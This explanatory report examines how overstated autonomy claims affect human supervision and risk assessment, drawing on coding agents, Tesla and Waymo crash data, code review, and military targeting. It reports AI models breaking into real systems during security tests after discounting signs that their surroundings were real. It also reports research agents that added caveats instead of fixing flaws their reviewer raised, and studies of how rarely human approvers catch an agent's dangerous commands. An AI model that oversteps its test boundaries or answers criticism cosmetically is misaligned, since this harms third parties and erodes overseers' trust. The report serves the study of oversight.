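A bigger problem arose when the agents reached Linux. Until then, each could work on a different failing test. Linux was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

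Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. The result worked unless Claude's compiler had mishandled something in that selection, in which case the agent could narrow down the fault by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

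A person had to find this solution for the agents, and it required a finished compiler to compare with. A company building something new would have no such reference. Carlini does not say how many hours went into the tests, so readers cannot calculate how much human work went into each week of agent work.

The compiler was impressive but incomplete. It still calls on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the code it produces runs less efficiently than GCC's with every optimisation switched off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the writing of code. The agents wrote this compiler by themselves, but Carlini did much of the design and stewardship.

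### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose problems that, unlike building a compiler, have no simple test of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how the personality traits of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on.

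Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues recorded every human intervention, so their runs can be compared with Carlini's job by job:

| Job | C compiler | Two research runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Carlini | Authors of the original papers |
| Choosing the approach | Carlini set the requirements and part of the design, and agents picked the next piece of work | The agents |
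| Providing tests | Carlini, who kept adding to them | No test of the answer, but the researchers supplied AI reviewers |
| Restarting the work | A program written by Carlini | The researchers, who fixed a software bug and added 24 hours to the deadline |
| Correcting the course | Carlini, through new tests and specialised roles for agents | Nobody, apart from a request to make the finished papers readable |
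| Judging the result | Existing test suites and Carlini | Authors of the original papers |

The research agents had much less help. On a six-point scale, one paper scored 2 (reject) and the other 1 (strong reject).

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, although nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But they lacked judgement about the research. They started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

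The agents' own AI reviewer also rejected every draft over about 15 rounds, raising many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they did much less than six days of running time suggests.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. That is unlikely to have changed the verdict, since both papers broke the page limit and would have been rejected before review. Repeating one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The study's larger weakness is that it covers only two questions and tests models that newer ones have since replaced.

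The compiler project had a clear goal as well as Carlini's supervision, so comparing it with the papers doesn't show that more supervision would have saved them. But an experienced researcher who checked in after the first day could have told the agents to go back to the ideas they had dropped.

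## Do overstated claims make people supervise less carefully?

Critics of autonowashing argue that exaggerated claims lead people to believe a system can do more than it can, so they pay less attention when supervising it. On this view, people's catch rate (the share of the system's errors they stop before any harm results) falls.

Experiments show fairly clearly that claims about a system change what people believe about it. There is less evidence that those beliefs lead people to watch the system less or miss more errors. People also supervise badly when nobody has misled them.

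### What a name can change

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, describes a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. Each answered questions about two of five names for Level 2 systems, without being told which carmaker used them or how the systems worked. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

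The people in this survey had only a system's name to judge by, whereas a car owner also has a manual, warnings and experience. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, studied drivers in a situation closer to an owner's. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and trained them all on Cadillac's Super Cruise, with the car's logos covered.

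Half of the drivers learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the car could do and how much work it would save. Drivers read a booklet, watched a video or rode along for a demonstration. Both versions gave the same safety information and nothing false, but the AutonoDrive booklet showed a driver smiling with their hands behind their head. All the drivers answered questions before and after driving about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

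| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the car does not respond to vehicles beside it | 84% | 44% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take back the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

All but two of the 90 drivers understood that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over, but the branding changed what people thought the car would do if they failed to watch. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would prevent a collision in all eight situations on the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. A disclaimer telling drivers to pay attention may do little good, because most already know they should.

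The name, the wording, the pictures and the demonstrator's enthusiasm all varied together, so the experiment cannot show how much the name did alone.

### Does more confidence mean less watching?

Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the results for hands and feet show confidence but not inattention. Singer and Jenness's on-road measures did not include where people looked.

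The study came closest to testing supervision when the car reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet of the same title (2020) presents the AutonoDrive group's slow responses as a finding. But the percentages amount to about eight or nine slow drivers in that group against two in the other, and the full study found that branding had no statistically significant effect on whether people took longer than four seconds to respond. The car also beeped and flashed a red light at the handover, so the test measured how people respond to an alarm. A Level 2 driver must also catch mistakes that the car has not detected.

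In a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness summarise, drivers who had read material promoting trust in the system looked away from the road more. They were also less likely to step in when the automation's behaviour was questionable, slower to respond in an emergency and more likely to crash. However, the simulated car was Level 3, which lets its user look away, and the drivers were in no physical danger, so the effect on someone supervising a real Level 2 car could be smaller.

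Among owners, a system's name is a poor guide to who misuses it. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that, in a survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Yet the name "Super Cruise" had misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in the survey of names. Super Cruise users may have got the idea that their cars were self-driving from advertisements that show drivers clapping along to a song, or from the car itself, which lets them drive hands-free. The three groups also differed in age and sex.

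The design of the controls matters too. Some cars let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching the system off. Drivers of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other drivers to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

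*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two small studies that recorded what people did over a month. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo with a modestly named system, "Pilot Assist". All three groups of drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than without it, and one group was distracted more than 30% of the time.

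In the other study, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it and set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half of these came when a driver had a hand on the wheel but was apparently not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel, and they looked away more around the reminders, so counting only escalated warnings would have made them seem more attentive over time.

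### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. The owner will need to catch a mistake two or three times a year. On all the other trips, nothing bad happens if the owner looks away, so the owner comes to believe that watching is unnecessary.

Singer and Jenness saw beliefs shift this way within a single drive. In the DriveAssist group, which had received the more cautious training, the share who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. An earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that practice corrected drivers' mistaken beliefs about adaptive cruise control. Singer and Jenness suggest that their participants differed because they rarely met situations that tested their beliefs. If so, drivers can hold mistaken beliefs about a car for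 longer when the car is more reliable.

Watching the system work also had a clearer effect on the handover than branding did. People who had ridden along for a demonstration were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds, a statistically significant difference.

A more reliable system can cause more harm if its supervisor becomes less careful. Suppose a system makes ten errors a month and its supervisor catches nine, so one gets through. If an update then cuts the errors to four, but the supervisor checks less carefully because errors are rare and catches only half, two get through.

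Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured a decline in how carefully people supervise an agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which the agent asked permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

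Anthropic did not vary how it described the agent, so marketing cannot account for the drop. Loss of attention probably explains much of it, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. But even early on, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so long sessions do not explain most of the failure. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better.

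The company had an interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have blocked just under 90%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests tire people out, but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

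Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But users reject 39% of its plans. A plan contains more to disagree with, and the decision to approve it deserves some thought. This supports asking people to approve a few important steps instead of every command.

### A driver who knew he had to watch

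The California case against Tesla depended on what a reasonable consumer would believe, while the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to consider what one driver did.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

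The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence before trial. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn him or apply its emergency brakes. The parties disputed whether pressing the pedal had disabled automatic braking.

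McGee testified that he had known it was his job to watch the road and that the car would not stop for signs or traffic lights. But he also thought it would stop for a parked car. He understood his duty, as did most of the drivers in Singer and Jenness's experiment, but he misjudged what the car would do if he neglected it.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes McGee's belief to Tesla's marketing, but the evidence for that is mixed. Judge Beth Bloom found no evidence that McGee had seen a Tesla commercial describing the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons", or had heard Elon Musk's statements about the car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without using their hands.

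His own experience may have mattered as much. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. Tesla now suspends use for a week after five lockouts, which would probably have stopped him for a time, since many of his lockouts came less than ten minutes apart.

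Before the trial, Tesla said a distracted driver had caused the crash, as drivers had done "since cellphones were invented" (Fortune, 2025). An expert for the victims' side conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. But Judge Bloom held that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, given his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

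In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

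Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing the company when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages concern Tesla's own conduct, which the jury could have found reprehensible even if the driver was more to blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July.

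Judge Bloom had dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial, so the jury was deciding whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn about its risks. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how much marketing contributed to the crash.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code usage found that experienced users turn off approval requests in more of their sessions than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Turning off approval requests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are supervising less carefully. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

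That would be a sensible change, since the testers caught so few dangerous commands when they approved requests one at a time. It is also a small change, an increase of only four turns in every hundred. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions may also have increased partly because users who have turned requests off can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. They would interrupt more even if they objected no more often. People who have used the tool for hundreds of sessions are also the ones who found it worth keeping, and they may give it harder tasks.

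Neither figure shows how many of the agent's mistakes people catch. A user might interrupt only to add a forgotten detail, and one who never interrupts might be watching closely or not at all.

### Twice the code for reviewers to read

At software companies, colleagues usually review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product, which gives them a second chance to catch mistakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year.

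They reached the target after ten months, by which time about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-authored. The study's cautious estimate is that adopting and using AI raised each developer's output by about 46%, and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the doubling.

The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them. Applying the review shares in the study to that growth gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to handle:

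| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

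The most likely cause is too much work rather than overestimating what AI can do, although reviewers were not asked what they believed. Reviewers still checked the AI's work. AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, since a lot of obviously broken code would have raised it. But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and undoes the whole change instead of patching the fault. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

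Some faults also stay hidden. A change that accidentally lets one customer read another's files might work smoothly for months, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only when someone has to modify it. The share can also fall while the number of reverts rises. That happened here, where reverts per developer grew 1.4 times.

There are therefore several possible explanations for why the share of changes reverted has stayed flat. The AI reviewers may catch as much as people did, the changes may contain fewer errors, or more errors may be going undetected. To find out which, the company could plant harmless faults in a sample of changes, as in Anthropic's experiment, and count how many its human and automated reviewers catch.

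## How do wrong beliefs about autonomy distort risk assessment?

When a person supervises a machine, the accident record contains only the errors that neither of them caught, so it is a poor guide to what the machine would do with less supervision or none. People who assess risk therefore also need the reviewers' catch rate, which a company can measure by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers stop.

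### The arithmetic of a catch rate

A simple model connects the three quantities:

Harm rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a machine makes one harmful error in every 1,000 tasks. This is what happens with different supervisors:

| Supervisor | Catch rate | Harm per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 1 |
| Less attentive | 60% | 4 |
| None | 0% | 10 |

Suppose a machine has one accident in 10,000 tasks while a human supervisor prevents nine others. An assessor who believes that nobody intervenes will conclude that the machine is ten times safer than it is. This mistake does little harm while the supervisor stays, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses the accident record to argue for removing the supervisor.

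Assessors can also overestimate how many harmful actions a human supervisor will stop. If they assume 90% and the real rate is 60%, they underestimate harm by a factor of four, because 40% of the harmful actions get through instead of 10%. In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, people refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands.

A good human supervisor prevents crashes that the machine would have caused, so the accident record reveals less about how safe the machine is on its own. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* describes about 2.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2010 and 2016 with a person behind the wheel. There were 14 crashes, and the other driver was at fault in all of them. Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes if the person had been unable to take over, all caused by Waymo's car.

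The model leaves out the errors that people introduce, such as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin or the fence that a Tesla remote operator hit. These errors add to the harm rate, and they matter more as machines improve. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 tasks, a supervisor who catches 90% of its errors prevents 900 per million tasks, which easily makes up for a few human mistakes. If the machine improves to one error in 100,000, the same supervisor prevents only nine per million and would make the system slightly worse by introducing ten.

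The model also treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to catch, which they rarely are.

### What Waymo's test drivers caught

Few companies have published enough data to calculate a catch rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019, with trained operators at the wheel. It also covers 65,000 miles driven without operators in 2019 and 2020. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done next and how other road users would have reacted.

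| Type of contact | Happened | Would have happened without the takeover | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 13% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Angled, as when one car turns across another | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| Other | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| All | 18 | 29 | 62% |

One of the 18 actual contacts happened with nobody behind the wheel. Excluding it, the operators prevented 29 of the remaining 46 contacts, or 63%. An assessor who ignored the operators' interventions would have counted only 17 contacts and thought the software about 2.7 times safer than the simulations implied.

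The overall figure combines types of crash that operators prevented at very different rates. They prevented nearly all the angled collisions but could do little about being hit from behind, often while stopped. A catch rate measured on one mix of errors may therefore be badly wrong for another.

More than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to any contact, so there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers. Someone who counted each one as a caught error would have put the catch rate above 99.9% and thought the software far worse than it was.

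These results depend on Waymo's own models of how people react. Operators prevented 63% of the contacts, but this is not quite the share of the software's errors that they caught, because nearly all the contacts also involved a mistake by another road user. Tesla's customers, who lack the operators' training, might do worse.

### How much safer is a supervised Tesla?

According to Electrek, Tesla reports on its safety page one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference. How much of that difference is due to the software depends on what Tesla counts as a crash, which cars and roads it compares, and whether the software or the human driver prevented the other crashes.

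Tesla counts a crash of one of its own cars when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For the American average, it uses federal data on crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla says that, of the federal sources it considered, this one best matches the severity of its major collisions. But Reuters (2026) pointed out that the same source also records airbag deployments. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid an earlier version of the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold.

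The cars differ as well. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for its own cars when people drive them manually, which allow a closer comparison:

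| Compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver | 660,000 | 8 times |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Tesla calls the comparison within its fleet the most direct and statistically valid one, but its executives have preferred to cite the larger numbers. The chief financial officer told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer".

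Even the factor of 2.4 overstates FSD's safety advantage if people use it on easier roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. In its November 2025 report, Tesla estimated that the average American car had a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. If FSD and manual drivers both crashed at exactly those rates, FSD would still travel about 20% further between collisions because more of its miles are on highways. This explains little of an eightfold difference but a noticeable part of a 2.4-fold one.

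The filing also breaks down the results by road type. On arterial roads, FSD's major-collision rate was 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but the difference was 40% on local streets, which made up only 4% of FSD's miles. Tesla could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and it tells regulators not to read the results as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

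Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the remaining problems are too serious to draw any conclusion from the data. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he argues that FSD probably covers easier miles than manual driving does, and cites reports that it turns off in sun glare, when driving is riskier for people too. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD.

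Koopman also objects that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. That would affect manually driven Teslas too, so it is a bigger problem for the comparison with the American average than for the comparison within Tesla's fleet. Koopman thinks a fair test might or might not find that turning FSD on makes driving more dangerous.

### Who gets credit for the crashes that didn't happen?

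Even after these corrections, the figures still reflect the driver's contribution. Tesla says in its filing that its low collision rates result partly from the driver's ability to take over, and that judging FSD only on how it carries out manoeuvres would mischaracterise its design. This is a reasonable description of a Level 2 system, but it means the figure of 5.3 million miles reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software.

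Elon Musk has used Tesla's safety statistics as if they described the software alone. In November 2025 he told shareholders, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive", and said Tesla would check the statistics before deciding. But those statistics come from drivers who were not supposed to be texting. Tesla had not approved texting when Reuters published its investigation six months later.

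The catch rate model gives an idea of what could happen if drivers stopped watching. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many collisions its drivers prevent, so the table tries several values:

| Share of major collisions that drivers prevent | Miles per major collision without them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 2.7 million |
| 58% | 2.2 million, as in manually driven Teslas with active safety features |
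| 88% | 640,000, close to Tesla's American average |
| 99% | 53,000 |

If Tesla's drivers prevent as large a share of potential crashes as Waymo's test operators did, the software alone would crash slightly more often than a person driving a Tesla with active safety features. The drivers, cars and crash definitions differ too much for this to be an estimate, but it shows that software can have a good supervised record without being ready to drive alone.

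Federal crash reports offer a partial check on Tesla's figures. From January to September 2026, Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance, 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere. Drive Tesla Canada reports that owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD early in the year. If they kept up that pace for all nine months, there was one airbag crash every 5.7 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure.

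The calculation is rough because the reports also cover Autopilot, the mileage includes other countries, and both numbers come from Tesla. Still, it suggests that the eightfold claim is flawed mainly because of the comparison it makes, rather than because many crashes are missing.

The reports can't establish a trend in safety without mileage data. Motorhead found that highway airbag crashes rose 160% in a year and other airbag crashes rose 186%, but FSD use was also growing quickly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers, but this doesn't measure how often either crashes.

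### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

A driverless fleet has no driver to prevent collisions, so its crash rate is much better evidence of what the software can do. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which made an independent study possible. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Per million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes of the kind people would report to the police, and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

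The definition of a crash mattered here too, but in the other direction. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read each incident description and judged that only 22% of the automated vehicles' crashes were serious enough to count. If that share applied to Waymo's driverless miles, counting every reported crash would have given nearly six crashes per million miles and made its cars look worse than human drivers.

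IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excludes crashes with a supervising driver, leaving 64 of the 89 Waymo crashes that were serious enough to count. Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

Waymo's peer-reviewed work supports similar conclusions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo (2026) has since reported 82% fewer airbag crashes over 220 million miles in five areas.

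| | Tesla with FSD | Waymo without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 8 times as far between major collisions | 5.6 times as far between airbag crashes |
| Roads | All types, mostly highways | Compared with people on surface streets in the same areas |
| Crash definition | Airbag crashes against tow-away crashes | Airbag crashes on both sides |
| Who prevented crashes | Software and a driver in the car | Software, with advice from remote staff |

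Waymo's smaller number is much stronger evidence of autonomy than Tesla's, though a reader who compared only the first row would rank Tesla ahead. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the number doesn't show how they would do elsewhere.

Tesla's robotaxis should eventually provide the same kind of evidence about its own software. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million miles, which is three times the human rate in the IIHS study. But if only 22% of those crashes were serious enough for a police report, the rate would be 2.6 per million, lower than the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025. These counts can't establish the claim in Motorhead's headline that the robotaxis have become less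 safe than humans.

### When limits hide what a system can do

Assessors also underestimate a system when they treat the restrictions on its use as a measure of its ability. As Tesla correctly says in its filing, a Level 2 label does not measure capability. The company's robotaxis run a modified version of the software that customers must supervise in their own cars. An assessor who assumed in 2024 that a Level 2 system could not drive an empty car would have been unprepared for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin.

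The same applies to software agents if there is a deployment overhang. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 customer refunds a month, one of which is wrong, and staff catch 90% of the wrong ones. The company pays out one bad refund every ten months. Impressed by this record, the company lets the agent issue refunds without approval and gives it ten times as many cases. It now pays out ten bad refunds a month, a hundred times as many as before, although the model hasn't changed.

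The earlier record was accurate, but it described the agent working under limits that the company could remove by changing a setting. Removing a limit often means the agent does more tasks with fewer checks, and it may also let the agent do things that the record doesn't cover. Assessing such a system requires testing it without the limits, somewhere its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

### When the test is not isolated

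That kind of test is safe only if the model is isolated from outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) discusses four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Meta has confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

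In the catch rate model, perfect isolation means a catch rate of 100%. Testers can then ask for behaviour they would never permit elsewhere, because none of it can get out. If the isolation fails, the catch rate can fall to zero while the system is using its full capabilities on a harmful task. People who believe the isolation works also have less reason to monitor what gets through it.

Even a small chance that a test's isolation will fail is worth including in a risk assessment. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests in which a model attempts a break-in, and one test in 200 has a working connection to the outside. The laboratory should expect five attempts that could reach a real target, but an assessor who assumed every test was isolated would expect none. The failures may also occur together, because one mistake in a shared configuration exposes every test that uses it.

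The isolation failed, and Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. An assessor would need to consider both how likely the barrier is to fail and what the model does when there are signs that it has failed.

### "A human makes the final decision"

Companies and governments often answer worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. This establishes that someone could catch an error, but not how often they would. That depends on how much time the person has and whether they have any information that could reveal the mistake.

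The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has produced a bitter dispute about how wrong beliefs about autonomy distort risk assessment. Maven, an AI-based military system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

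Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (reported by The Next Web that month).

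If a single officer had approved a thousand targets in 24 hours, each would have received an average of 86 seconds. With 20 officers on duty throughout, each target could have received nearly half an hour. Nobody can tell whether the approvals were careful without knowing how many people made them and how long they spent.

More time might not have helped if the intelligence was out of date. An officer who checks a target against the same old records the software used will find a match, however long the check takes. The officer would almost never catch that error, even if they caught most others. To catch it, someone would have needed a recent image of the site, or a warning that they received and took seriously.

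Palantir's reply and the officials' account of the intelligence could both be correct, because software can process bad data as designed. But Palantir's reply would not settle whether people relied on the system too much. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what the approving officers saw, how long they had to decide, and how often they rejected the system's proposed targets.

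## What must companies disclose about human involvement, and do the rules work?

Investigators can judge how much people contributed to a decision or a drive only if the company kept records and will hand them over. Companies often have reasons not to do either. They gain from claiming a lot of autonomy to buyers and investors, but claiming less can spare them permits and reports to regulators, and can shift blame to the user in court. Tesla told the California DMV that its finished feature would be Level 2 shortly before its chief executive told investors that the car would drive itself.

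Rules that rely on the company's own label have the same problem. Whether a carmaker needs the California DMV's permission depends on the feature's level, which the carmaker itself assigns. In 2026 the department gave itself the power to look beyond that label. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that officials deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous may rely on the maker's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media. A company that shows off a car driving itself could therefore undermine its own claim that the car is only Level 2.

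### Rules about names and advertising

California, Great Britain and China have all tried to stop carmakers from overstating what driver assistance can do.

| | California | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules ban | Misleading claims about a car's autonomy | Eight terms for vehicles without official authorisation, and other marketing likely to confuse drivers | False or exaggerated claims about driver assistance |
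| Who enforces them | DMV | Transport secretary, plus the competition authority under consumer law | Industry ministry and market regulator, among others |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the licence to make or sell cars | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine | Loss of the business licence |
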